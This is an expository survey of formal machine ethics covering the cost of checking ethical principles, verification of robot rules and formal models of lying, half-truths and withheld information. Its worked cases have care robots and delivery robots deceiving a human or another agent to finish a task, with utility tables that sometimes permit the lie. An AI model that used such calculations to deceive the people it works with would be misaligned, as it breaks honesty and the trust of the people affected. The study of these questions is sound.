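For the do-no-harm principle, a short proof that a plan is impermissible consists of one harm and one set of actions to delete. Anyone can check the proof by running the shortened plan and seeing whether the harm disappears. Finding the right set is harder, because a plan with ten actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sub-plans, counting the full plan and the empty one, and a plan with thirty actions has more than a billion. Only plans that end with some harm require this search, since a plan that ends without any passes immediately.

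To show that a shortcut is unlikely, Lindner and colleagues translate a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT into a plan. The puzzle asks whether a row of switches can be set so that every condition on a list holds, where any one of three switch settings is enough to satisfy a condition. In the plan, each switch has an action that turns it on, and deleting that action leaves the switch off. Later actions record which conditions hold. The next-to-last action removes a harm if all the conditions hold, and the last action brings the harm back, like mopping a floor and then wetting it again. The harm is avoidable if and only if deleting the last action, along with some or none of the switch actions, leaves the switches in an arrangement that solves the puzzle. A fast deletion test would therefore also give a fast way to solve 3SAT.

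The utilitarian check needs a different search, because to show that a plan is impermissible, a program has to find a better state and a sequence of actions that leads to it. This is ordinary planning, which is known to be in PSPACE. Lindner and colleagues also show that checking even a trivial plan can be as hard as solving any planning problem. They take any planning problem and add two facts worth 1 each, while everything else is worth 0. One new action makes the first fact true at any time. Another makes the second fact true, but only after the agent has solved the original problem. A plan that contains only the first new action totals 1, so it is impermissible if and only if the agent can reach a total of 2, which is possible exactly when the original problem has a solution.

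The Asimovian rule is just as hard because the program must run a planner for each harm to check whether any sequence of actions would avoid it.

These results describe the worst case, and they depend on which alternatives the program compares. If a designer supplies a short list of complete plans, as Limarga and colleagues assume, the utilitarian check only has to run each plan and compare the totals, while the deletion test for do no harm still has to search through sub-plans. Do no harm then takes more computation to check than the utilitarian principle, but it takes less when the alternatives include everything the agent could do.

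### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an error that they made themselves while programming a smart home. The home ran on Juno, a system that combines HERA with software for checking agent programs, and it applied the principle of double effect. A fire had broken out after dark. The model contained these equations:

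lights_on := turn_lights_on

people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight

people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see

people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

Having the lights on was worth −1 because it uses resources, and people being safe was worth 10. The home could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither.

| Option | People leave | Total value |
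|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 |
| Lights only | No | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt only | No | 0 |
| Both | Yes | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The utilitarian principle permits only doing both. Double effect forbids this because a bad fact, worth −1, is a means to a good one. The lights allow people to see, which allows them to leave, which makes them safe. Double effect also requires a positive total, which the other three options lack. It therefore permits none of the options, and in the published design of Juno, an agent without a permissible action does nothing.

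If every fact with a negative value counts as a harm, the do-no-harm principle also forbids turning on the lights. It permits doing nothing or attempting an evacuation in the dark.

Dennis and Fisher say they hadn't fully grasped the conditions of double effect, and they couldn't at first agree with their co-authors on a solution. They now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of having the lights on. Double effect would then tolerate it as a side effect of the rescue, but do no harm would still forbid turning on the lights because doing so would cause something bad.

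Moving the negative value would not fully repair the published simplified model. Double effect also requires at least one intended consequence with a positive value, and neither of the model's intended consequences, that the lights are on and that people leave the house, has one. The designer would also have to list people's safety as an intended consequence.

Dennis's talk *Verifiable Machine Ethics* uses different values for the same home and assigns −1 to leaving the house. Because leaving is the means to safety, double effect would then forbid the evacuation even in daylight. The Juno model that Dennis and colleagues published in 2021 avoids this by setting the value of leaving to 0 during a fire.

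Each value looks reasonable on its own, and most people would probably approve the list. Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholder approval can't guarantee that an ethical system is correct, because people who approve the values may not foresee what the principle does with them.

### What a proof establishes

Model checking is one way to find such errors. Here the model checker explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated requirement always holds. If it doesn't, the checker returns a counterexample, which here would be a fire at night. Dennis and colleagues used one to check this requirement for two other versions of the smart home, one utilitarian and one based on Kant's rule against using people merely as means:

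□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

The sign □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". B(fire) means the agent believes there is a fire, and D(evacuate) means it attempts an evacuation. The checker went through all combinations and sequences of contexts, such as night, children making noise and a parent wrapping presents, and proved that both versions meet the requirement.

The proof covers only what the formula states. A home that attempted an evacuation in the dark and left the lights off would satisfy it, even though nobody could get out. A home with a broken smoke detector would also satisfy it, because it would never register that there was a fire.

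Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of requirement, one of which is about whether the program applies its rules correctly. Their example is a robot that follows Asimov's laws when a person walks towards danger. The model checker tried every way in which two or three possible tasks could rank under each law. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only if every other task violated the first or second. The check shows that the robot follows Asimov's laws, but it doesn't show that following them is desirable.

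The other kind concerns whether the rules are right, so the designer has to specify the correct choice in particular scenarios. In one, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing and may be able to use an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines or a field with people. The model checker varied which of these sites were available and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft used the road only if there was no empty field.

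Scenarios work best as tests when people agree on the answer, as they do about a burning house. They can't be used to settle the trolley case, because people disagree about the answer. Dennis and colleagues add that someone has to decide whose values count, and that the same methods could encode unethical behavior equally well.

### Further verification work

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, carry out both kinds of check on a single example. A care robot brings a competent adult patient her medicine, and she refuses it. The robot can accept her decision, try again later or try again now. Dyoub and Lisi write the robot's rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Three rules derive the risk to the patient from the severity of her illness and her mental condition. Under three more, the robot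 accepts her decision if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again now if it is high. Each rule has a certainty factor that expresses how much confidence to place in it.

Dyoub and Lisi verify the rules by converting them into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which conclusions trigger which further rules. They check for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules, and report none. These checks detect only structural errors. The rules would still pass if someone swapped "accept" and "try again now", even though the robot would then give up on patients in danger and keep pressing those who were fine.

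Validation compares the rules with a reference model based on the judgement of experts in the field. The comparison shows that the robot's rules do not account for the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. They also do not tell the robot to try again later when the immediate risk is low but the long-term consequences are significant.

After adding both, Dyoub and Lisi run two numerical tests. In the first, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The program multiplies the smaller number by the rule's certainty factor of 0.9, which gives "high risk" a value of 0.72, above the required 0.7. In the second test, "try again later" should also exceed 0.7 but reaches only 0.64, so they conclude that the model still contains errors.

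The fault seems to lie in the reference model. The second test applies two rules in succession, each with a certainty factor of 0.8 taken from that model. Even if every input were completely true, the result could not exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With the actual inputs it should be about 0.51, but the published calculation omits the second factor. The reference model therefore fails its own test.

Other researchers verify requirements that apply over time. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine operators for obligation, permission and prohibition with temporal operators such as "always". According to *Formal Raising*, they used an automated theorem prover to evaluate a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model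 for Ethical Decisions*, apply model checking to an autonomous system whose actions they classify as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies a similar logic to an ongoing mental health study that uses people's financial data. Its requirements come from the institution's ethics review, a data protection assessment, earlier research and the EU's AI Act. This partly answers the complaint about intuitions, because people other than the programmers influenced the requirements.

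Systems that learn their behavior are harder to check because they contain no separate list of rules. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) present one algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and another that modifies its policy to meet them. They demonstrate the algorithms on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' decisions.

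*Formal Raising* describes verifying the internals of large language models as unrealistic with current techniques, and proposes verifying the parts around them, such as tool calls, memory operations and safety-critical decisions. Even there, some component has to translate a real situation into the facts that the rules mention. A rule against manipulating people works only if the system recognises manipulation, which a proof about the rule can't guarantee.

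## Lying to another agent to get a task done

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes false, made so that the hearer will believe it. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, write this definition in a logic of belief, intention and communication. Agent a lies to agent b about a statement σ if and only if

C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

Here C_ab σ means that a communicates σ to b, B_a ¬σ means that a believes σ is false, and I_a B_b σ means that a intends b to believe σ. Each agent can be a person or a machine.

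This definition depends only on what the speaker does, believes and intends, whereas the utilitarian and do-no-harm principles depend on the consequences. A lie can add three kinds of fact to the consequence set: the hearer has a false belief, acts on it, and later trusts the speaker less. The verdict on the lie depends on which of these facts the designer includes and the value each is given.

Formal work on this question is fairly new. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* that machine ethics research has focused on physical actions, with much less systematic attention to lying, telling the truth and withholding information.

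### The care robot and Mr Smith

One of the few worked cases is the HERA example of the robot that lies to get an elderly man to exercise. The man, Mr Smith, is very unmotivated, so the robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it can't motivate him. Lindner and colleagues model the lie as an action a1 that starts a chain:

c1 := a1 (Mr Smith has a false belief)

c2 := c1 (he is motivated to exercise)

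c3 := c2 (he exercises regularly)

c4 := c3 (he is healthy)

Lying has a total utility of 4 (5 for health and −1 for the false belief), and refraining has a total of −5 (for ill health), so the utilitarian principle permits only lying. The principle of double effect forbids lying because the false belief is the means by which the robot makes Mr Smith healthy.

The HERA paper gives no do-no-harm verdict for this case, but one follows from the but-for test. Mr Smith would not have the false belief without the lie, so the do-no-harm principle forbids lying. As in the trolley case, refraining counts as causing nothing, so the principle permits refraining and conflicts with the utilitarian one.

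The size of the penalty affects only the utilitarian verdict. The utilitarian principle would permit the lie even if the false belief were worth −10, which would make both options total −5. Do no harm forbids the lie if the false belief has any negative value.

Harm avoidance forbids both options, since each ends with a harm that the other avoids. The verdict of the no-new-harm principle depends on whether Mr Smith is healthy at the start, which the HERA model doesn't specify. If he is already in ill health, refraining adds no new harm and is the only permitted option. If he is healthy, the principle forbids both.

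A robot with more options might not need to lie. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar story based on the film *Robot & Frank*. The robot can either beg Frank to exercise or exploit his affection by falsely telling him that it faces decommissioning if he doesn't stay healthy. The paper treats lying as intrinsically bad and begging as neutral. A deontological rule that forbids any plan containing a bad action therefore forbids lying and permits begging.

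The utilitarian and do-no-harm principles would agree if the designer used HERA's values and begging worked as well as lying. Begging would then have a total utility of 5, compared with 4 for lying, and would also satisfy do no harm. If Frank ignored the robot's begging, he would stay unhealthy and the two principles would conflict again.

### Moving the penalty from the belief to the lie

Lindner and colleagues also mention a model of the case that they call deontological, where the designer assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of to the false belief.

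| What is worth −1 | Total for lying | Utilitarian | Do no harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false belief | 4 | Lie | Refrain | Forbids lying |
| The act of lying | 5 | Lie | Lie, refrain | Forbids lying |

The utilitarian total covers only consequences, so it rises to 5. The lie no longer has a bad consequence, so the do-no-harm principle permits both lying and refraining. Double effect still forbids the lie because it also requires that the act itself not be bad.

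A designer who marks lying as bad presumably wants to discourage it, but the change removes the only reason to forbid it under the do-no-harm principle. The planning formalism in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* allows the same mistake because it doesn't require an action's value to match the values of its effects. It keeps these values separate because some principles treat actions as good or bad regardless of their effects. In Frank's case, penalizing only the act of lying would make lying and begging tie at 5, so the utilitarian principle would permit both.

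One remedy is to add the fact "the robot has lied", which becomes true when the robot lies and stays true. If this fact has a value of −1, it lowers the utilitarian total by 1, and the do-no-harm principle forbids every lie, including lies that nobody believes.

### Two robots and one lift

In this constructed case, robot A is carrying medicine to an upper floor of a hospital, and robot B reaches the only lift just before A does. If A stays silent, B takes the lift and the medicine arrives late. If A tells B that the lift is broken, B believes it and takes a long ramp instead, so A can use the lift and deliver on time. On-time delivery is worth 5 and late delivery is worth 0.

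This is an operational lie, which means a lie told to another agent in order to complete a task. The closest formal definition is what Sakama and colleagues call a lie with an objective:

I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

In the lift case, σ is "the lift is broken" and φ is "the ramp is the best way up". A intends B to believe φ and doesn't think B already believes it. A thinks B would infer φ from σ. A believes σ is false but communicates it to B.

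The definition doesn't require A to intend that B believe σ itself. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who falsely tells a salesperson on the phone that she has something on the stove. She needs the salesperson to believe that she can't talk, but not that she is cooking.

Five versions of the lift case show how the verdicts depend on the values and the options:

1. B's false belief is worth 0.
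2. B's false belief is worth −1.
3. As in version 2, but B's detour also harms a patient who is waiting for B, which is worth −7.
4. As in version 2, but B would give up the lift at no cost if A asked.
5. As in version 2, but late delivery is a harm worth −5.

| Version | Lie | Silence | Ask | Utilitarian permits | Do no harm permits | Harm avoidance permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | – | Lie | Lie, silence | Lie, silence |
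| 2 | 4 | 0 | – | Lie | Silence | Silence |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | – | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | Ask | Ask, silence | Ask, silence |
| 5 | 4 | −5 | – | Lie | Silence | None |

In version 1, lying satisfies both principles, and the utilitarian principle makes it obligatory. In version 2, the principles conflict because the lie causes a harm but still has the higher total utility.

Both principles forbid the lie in version 3, but only the utilitarian verdict depends on the harm to the patient. If that harm were worth −3 instead of −7, lying would total 1 and the principles would conflict again. In version 4, asking satisfies both principles.

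Version 5 has the same totals as the case of Mr Smith. The do-no-harm principle permits silence because nothing A did caused the late delivery. Harm avoidance forbids silence because lying would have prevented the delay, and it forbids lying because silence would have prevented the false belief. The no-new-harm principle gives the same verdicts as harm avoidance in all five versions because none of the harms is present at the start.

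The table includes silence as an option even though it makes the medicine late. Leaving that option out can change the harm-avoidance verdict, as with the parcel delivery that wakes a baby. If A's goal in version 2 is to deliver the medicine on time, lying is the only plan that Limarga and colleagues would consider, so harm avoidance would permit the lie, though the deletion test would still forbid it.

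In the planning model of Lindner and colleagues, A can also get around both principles by correcting the lie before the plan ends. Suppose A lies, delivers the medicine and then tells B the truth. B no longer believes the lie when the plan ends, so in version 2 the plan totals 5 and ends without harm. Both principles permit it, unless the designer adds a lasting fact such as "A has deceived B".

### Asking instead of lying

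*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for systems that work with people, discusses why anyone would want an agent that lies when it has no adversary. One possible use is belief shaping, in which the system tells a teammate something that will lead them to take actions the system estimates have higher utility. The book compares this with medicine, where people have long debated whether doctors may prescribe placebos or withhold information from patients.

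The system may be wrong about what is best for the team. In version 3, if A doesn't know about B's patient, it expects a total of 4 from lying, but the real total is −3. Asking B would avoid this mistake, because B knows about the patient and could refuse.

This advantage of asking is quite general. Suppose that the two robots have the same values, that B answers honestly, that asking costs nothing, and that B's detour would cause a loss of x, which B knows. If B takes the detour, the total is 5 − x, and if B takes the lift, it is 0. When A explains its errand and asks, B chooses the better result. When A lies, B takes the detour whatever it costs, and the false belief subtracts another point:

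max(5 − x, 0) ≥ 5 − x > 5 − x − 1

Asking is therefore always better than lying under these assumptions, so the utilitarian principle never permits the lie. If the false belief is worth 0, lying can at best tie with asking, and only if the detour's disutility is at most 5.

A lie can more easily benefit the liar when the agents have different interests or no time to talk. Sakama and colleagues describe lying as one of the strategic interactions between self-interested agents. They cite studies of the potential benefits of dishonesty in negotiation between software agents, in formal argumentation and in social interactions. But a lie that helps the liar can still fail the utilitarian test. If a negotiating program lies and its owner gains 10 points while the other side loses 12, the total is −2. The utilitarian principle forbids that lie if an honest negotiation would have totalled 0.

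Some languages for communication between programs rule out lies by definition. In Arcol, an agent may assert only what it believes. Sakama and colleagues quote the criticism that this makes Arcol unsuitable for negotiation and electronic commerce, where agents can't assume that others are sincere. FIPA-ACL, a standard language for software agents, has a similar rule for its "inform" message. Icard and colleagues note that other agents can't check whether a speaker follows the rule, because it concerns the speaker's private beliefs.

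The do-no-harm principle can also forbid honest requests. Suppose B would agree to take the ramp, but doing so would use some of its battery charge, a loss valued at −0.5. Asking then totals 4.5, still better than lying or silence. But B would have kept its charge without the request, so the deletion test forbids asking and permits only silence. The test ignores B's consent, which the autonomy condition proposed by Kim and colleagues takes into account. A request leaves B free to refuse, while a lie deprives it of the information it needs to decide.

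### Whether a false belief harms its holder

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in whether B's false belief is worth 0 or −1. That difference reverses the do-no-harm verdict on the lie, so a designer has to decide whether a false belief is bad in itself before applying the principle.

Icard and colleagues describe two views of what makes a lie bad. On a hedonist view, only pleasure or wellbeing has value, so truths and lies matter only through their effects on how people feel. On a pluralist view such as that of the philosopher G. E. Moore, knowledge has value in itself, so a lie is bad partly because of its effect on the hearer's beliefs. A designer who takes Moore's view has to add effects on beliefs to the model as separate consequences.

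In an example from Icard and colleagues, a prisoner may lie to interrogators. They assign −4 to killing and −3 to other harms, and leave out false beliefs because they consider their badness negligible by comparison. That is reasonable for a utilitarian sum when lives are at stake, but it would be a mistake in a do-no-harm model, because that principle doesn't weigh a false belief against anything.

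HERA's penalty of −1 follows the view of some consequentialists that lying is wrong because false beliefs are bad. This view's main attraction is that it explains why people object to being fooled even when it does them no other harm. But the penalty is fixed, so Mr Smith's belief that he may lose his companion counts as no worse than a mistaken belief about a lift.

A hedonist designer could instead object to lying to Mr Smith because the threat of losing the robot may frighten him. If the false belief is worth 0 and the distress −2, lying has a total value of 3. The utilitarian principle still permits the lie, but the do-no-harm principle forbids it because it caused the distress.

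Another approach is to ask what the hearer was entitled to expect, as Beckers and colleagues do with their default utilities. If truthful information is part of a patient's default, a carer's lie can harm the patient, but a poker player has no such default when an opponent bluffs. In the 1790s, the writer Benjamin Constant similarly argued that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it.

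Designers could also study which lies people accept from machines. *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (2014) studies this with moral dilemmas that vary the persuader, the circumstances and the strategy, which is sometimes lying. But such judgements would not settle the value of a false belief, because people may accept a lie they consider harmful if it does enough good.

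Treating false beliefs as harms also affects robots that never lie. Suppose an old sign has convinced B that the lift is out of order, and A knows that it works. The deletion test permits A to say nothing. Harm avoidance and remove harm forbid silence if A could correct the belief, since telling B the truth would remove a harm. Most people would find it tiresome for a robot to correct every false belief it could, but remove harm would require this, and so would harm avoidance unless a correction led to another avoidable harm.

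It is harder to argue that a false belief harms a machine. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) expresses doubt that machines, as people normally think of them, are similar enough to sentient beings for anyone to have utilitarian obligations towards them. If that is right, B's false belief has no value of its own, and version 1 is a better model than version 2.

Even then, the lie may harm people. If B reports the fault to a shared map of the building, other robots will avoid the lift, and a nurse may needlessly push a patient's bed up the ramp. These effects belong in the consequence set too. Version 1 is a fair description only if the false belief's only effect is that B takes the ramp.

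### Misleading without lying

A lie may fail to produce a false belief, and a true statement may produce one. Sakama and colleagues therefore distinguish lying, which depends on the speaker's attitude, from deception, which occurs only if the hearer ends up with a false belief. They also define three other kinds of dishonesty:

- Bullshit is a statement that the speaker believes neither true nor false.
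- Withholding information means not communicating something that the speaker believes, with the intention that the hearer not believe it.
- A half-truth is a statement that the speaker believes true, made so that the hearer will draw a conclusion that the speaker believes false.

In the paper's example of a half-truth, John tells Mary that he has a permanent job so that she will think his income is stable. He doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt.

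These distinctions show what a designer chooses by penalising either false beliefs or lies. The table applies both penalties to the lift case.

| What A does | B has a false belief | Do no harm, false belief worth −1 | Deontological rule, lying worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the lift is broken, and B believes it | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |
| Says the lift is broken, and B doesn't believe it | No | Permits | Forbids |
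| Says truthfully that a technician inspected the lift today, but not that she found no fault | Yes | Forbids | Permits |
| Doesn't mention a lift that B doesn't know about | No | Permits | Permits |

The third row assumes that B concludes the lift is broken. A robot penalized only for lying could learn to mislead others with true statements. If it were penalized only for causing false beliefs, it could lie without penalty to anyone who wouldn't believe it.

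The verdict also depends on the test for causation. Suppose A tells B that the lift is broken when the old sign has already convinced B of this. The deletion test permits the lie, because B would have had the false belief anyway. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* uses a simpler test, which counts a fact as caused if it holds at the end and is an effect of some action in the plan. If the model lists the false belief as an effect of lying, this test forbids the lie.

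Sakama and colleagues propose six maxims for agents that are going to be dishonest. Under three of them, an agent should lie, bullshit or withhold information only as much as it needs to achieve its objective. If "the lift is broken" is enough to send B up the ramp, A should not add that the repair will take all week. A larger lie takes the hearer further from reality and is more likely to be detected. If every false belief is worth −1, the longer story scores 3 instead of 4, so the shorter one is also better on the utilitarian principle, while the do-no-harm principle forbids both.

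The other three maxims rank the kinds of dishonesty. Under them, bullshit is better than a lie, withholding information is better than either, and a half-truth is better than all three because the speaker communicates something true. A utilitarian might instead rank withholding above a half-truth. If A sends B up the ramp by not mentioning a lift that B doesn't know about, B has no false belief and the total is 5. The half-truth about the technician gives B a false belief, and the total is 4.

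Sakama and colleagues treat the moral justification of dishonest acts as a separate question, and they don't claim that these maxims make dishonesty right.

### Lost trust and repeated lies

The ranking also affects how much trust an agent loses when it is caught being dishonest. If agents follow the maxims, one caught telling a half-truth may still be trustworthy in other respects, because it may be unwilling to lie. Sakama and colleagues conclude that an agent caught lying can no longer be trusted at all.

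To count this loss, the model has to cover more than one conversation. Suppose A and B meet at the lift every morning for ten days, with the values of version 2. If A lies every morning and B never finds out, lying totals 10 × 4 = 40, while silence totals 0. If B discovers the first lie that afternoon and ignores A from then on, lying totals 4, because A gains nothing after the first day. That is still better than silence, so losing the ability to deceive B alone doesn't change the utilitarian verdict.

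The verdict does change if A later needs B to believe something true. On the fifth day, A warns B about a wet floor. B ignores the warning, skids and injures a visitor, which is worth −7. The total for lying is now 4 − 7 = −3, so the utilitarian principle forbids it. By the deletion test, the lie also caused the injury, because B would have believed the warning if A had not lied on the first day. The do-no-harm principle would therefore forbid the lie even if B's false belief were worth 0.

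A program that evaluates each morning separately would compare 4 with 0 on the first day and permit the lie. The calculation includes the injury only if the designer represents trust as a fact that persists, makes later events depend on it, and evaluates the ten days as a single plan.

The framework of Icard and colleagues has some of what is needed to represent lost trust. In their example, interrogators check a location only if they find the prisoner's statement credible, and they may harm him if they uncover a lie. But the framework treats credibility as fixed, so the speaker's decisions can't influence it. To represent lost trust, a designer would have to make credibility a consequence of earlier statements.

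Even when it counts trust, the utilitarian principle has the uncomfortable result that a robot may tell more lies the better it is at hiding them, because undiscovered lies don't reduce trust. A larger penalty for B's false belief would only mean that a lie needs a larger benefit to be permitted.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* offers a different objection, which applies to undiscovered lies and to hearers that can't suffer. It relies on the generalization principle, which Kim and colleagues also use to rule out stealing a watch. Neither the principle nor its justification is specific to humans, so it also protects machines that are agents. In the paper's example, a person should not lie to a robot simply because lying is convenient.

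The same argument seems to rule out A's lie. If every robot in a hurry said the lift was broken, no robot would believe it, so the lie would stop working. But the result depends on how A describes its reasons. If A lies only when it is carrying urgent medicine and has no time to ask, such lies might be rare enough that other robots would still believe reports about the lift. The generalization principle would then permit the lie, even though the do-no-harm principle still forbids it in version 2.

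## False beliefs and uncertain outcomes

A permissibility function can take as input either the consequences the agent expects or those that actually follow, and the verdicts may differ. In the lift case, for example, if the robot doesn't know about the other robot's patient, the utilitarian principle permits the lie given the robot's beliefs but forbids it given the facts.

An agent can choose based only on its beliefs, whereas someone who judges the choice afterwards may know what happened. Baum and colleagues point out that ruling out impermissible options requires perfect knowledge of the current state of the world, and perhaps of the outcomes too. Machines never have such knowledge, so we should expect even a machine that applies its principle correctly to sometimes act in morally suboptimal ways.

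### Kant, Constant and *The Wall*

In 1796, Constant argued that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would be absurd, because we would owe the truth even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Kant replied in 1797 that the duty has no exceptions. He added that liars are answerable for the harm that results, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether their words are true.

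Icard and colleagues turn this dispute into a program, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), the source of their prisoner example. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists interrogate the anarchist Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. In the paper's simplified plot, Pablo first says Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. When they press him again, he says Ramon is at the cemetery. Pablo believes this is also false, but Ramon is there and dies as a result.

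The program sorts assertions by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
| The speaker doesn't believe it | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

"Madrid" is an objective lie and "the cemetery" is an erroneous lie. Pablo's intention was the same both times, but the outcomes were opposite.

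### Deriving expected and actual consequences

The program has two belief bases, which are lists of facts about the situation. One contains what Pablo believes and the other what is true. They differ in two ways: Pablo is wrong about where Ramon is, and he wrongly thinks that the Falangists would find "Madrid" credible. The same causal rules apply to both lists. In shortened form, four of the rules are:

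search(L) ← says(L) ∧ credible(L)

kill ← search(L) ∧ at(L)

escape ← evade ∧ search(Madrid)

harm ← search(L) ∧ ¬at(L) ∧ ¬escape

Here L is a place, and ← means that the event on the left happens if everything on the right holds. The Falangists search a place if Pablo names it and they find his answer credible. They kill Ramon if he is there. Otherwise, they harm Pablo for lying, unless he escapes while they are away searching Madrid.

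The totals below use the values given earlier (−4 for a killing and −3 for a harm). They follow from the rules if the Falangists also harm Pablo once for staying silent or for giving an answer they don't believe. The model lists both as reasons for harm.

| Pablo's decision | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Say "the family's house" | −4 | −3 |
| Say "the cemetery" | −3 | −4 |
| Say "Madrid" and escape if possible | 0 | −3 |
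| Stay silent | −3 | −3 |

Pablo expects the honest answer to be the worst, but the cemetery lie is actually the worst. His planned escape never becomes possible because nobody leaves to search Madrid.

### The verdicts on Pablo's lies

Icard and colleagues compare these moral theories:

- Deontologism, after Kant, forbids enabling a killing and forbids saying anything the speaker doesn't believe, without exception.
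- Principialism, after Constant, also forbids enabling a killing but allows exceptions to honesty. In its first form, speakers may lie to someone who doesn't deserve the truth, such as a murderer. In its second form, they may lie if they expect the truth to have worse consequences.
- Expected utilitarianism permits whatever has the highest total on the speaker's beliefs.
- Actual utilitarianism permits whatever has the highest total on the facts.

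They first judge each statement by itself, assuming that Pablo has no better alternative, such as silence or escape. The program then compares complete decisions, which can include both.

| Theory | "Madrid" by itself | "Cemetery" by itself | "Madrid" as a complete decision | "Cemetery" as a complete decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Principialism, both forms | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
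| Expected utilitarianism | Permits | Permits | Permits, with the escape | Forbids |
| Actual utilitarianism | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |

Only one verdict depends on whether the action is judged by itself or as part of a complete decision. By itself, the cemetery lie is permissible under expected utilitarianism because Pablo expects it to save Ramon. When complete decisions are compared, it is impermissible because its expected total of −3 is lower than the 0 for Madrid with an escape.

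When deontologism is applied to single statements, everything Pablo could say is impermissible, because an honest answer would enable a killing and any other answer would be dishonest. Staying silent would not enable a killing or be dishonest, so the same rules would permit it as a complete decision.

The second form of principialism compares a lie only with the honest answer. It permits the cemetery lie because Pablo can expect −3 from lying and −4 from answering honestly, even though he could also expect −3 from staying silent. A designer who wants lying to be a last resort would need a rule that also compares it with silence.

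None of these theories contains a separate do-no-harm principle. The closest is the rule against enabling a killing, which deontologism and both forms of principialism share. This rule is narrower than a do-no-harm principle because it doesn't cover the harm to Pablo, and it doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

Even so, the example shows how much a harm rule can depend on beliefs. If the rule is applied to what Pablo believes, it forbids naming the family's house and permits naming the cemetery. If it is applied to the facts, the verdicts are reversed. In principialism, the rule applies to what the speaker anticipates, so Ramon's death doesn't count against Pablo. Kant would count it against him, because he held that liars are answerable for the results of their lies.

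### Two variants and the model's limits

In the first variant, the Falangists do find "Madrid" credible, so they go there and both men survive. Icard and colleagues report that expected utilitarianism now singles out Madrid, while principialism still permits both lies. By their own definitions, however, this change can't affect expected utilitarianism's verdict, because it alters only the facts and Pablo already believed that "Madrid" was credible. The program had already singled out Madrid before the change. The actual total for Madrid with an escape does change, rising from −3 to 0, which makes it the best on the facts as well.

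In the second variant, a good friend who isn't a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon asks Pablo where Ramon is. Pablo lies and says he is in the cemetery. The first form of principialism forbids this lie because the friend hasn't lost the right to the truth, but the second form permits it because honesty would do more harm. Deontologism forbids the lies in both variants.

The model can't represent an unsure speaker because anything missing from a belief base counts as false. "Expected" therefore means what the agent believes will happen, not an average over several possibilities. The model also uses disbelief as a substitute for an intention to deceive, covers only one decision-maker, and assumes the causal rules are certain. Icard and colleagues leave for future work what an agent should do when its plan fails and it has to revise its beliefs. They offer the framework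 as a way to compare moral theories, not as a complete version of each one.

### Agents that know they are unsure

*Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) lets an agent consider several situations possible at once. It adds knowledge to the situation calculus, the logic of action that Limarga and colleagues use for plans. K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s considers s′ possible.

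The agent can narrow down the alternatives with a sensing action, which changes what it knows without changing the outside world. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) sets out the rule for updating K. After a sensing action a in situation s, the agent considers s″ possible if and only if there is a situation s* such that:

1. The agent considered s* possible before, so K(s*, s) holds.
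2. Carrying out a in s* leads to s″.
3. The sensed fact has the same truth value in s* as in s.

Suppose a self-driving car can't stop in time for a pedestrian. It can go straight and kill the pedestrian, or swerve into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road. The car doesn't know this, but it can look before choosing. For simplicity, the car considers only two possibilities, that the side road is empty or that two people are on it.

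| Option | Deaths if the side road is empty | Deaths if two people are there |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve | 0 | 2 |
| Look, then choose the option with fewer deaths | 0 | 1 |

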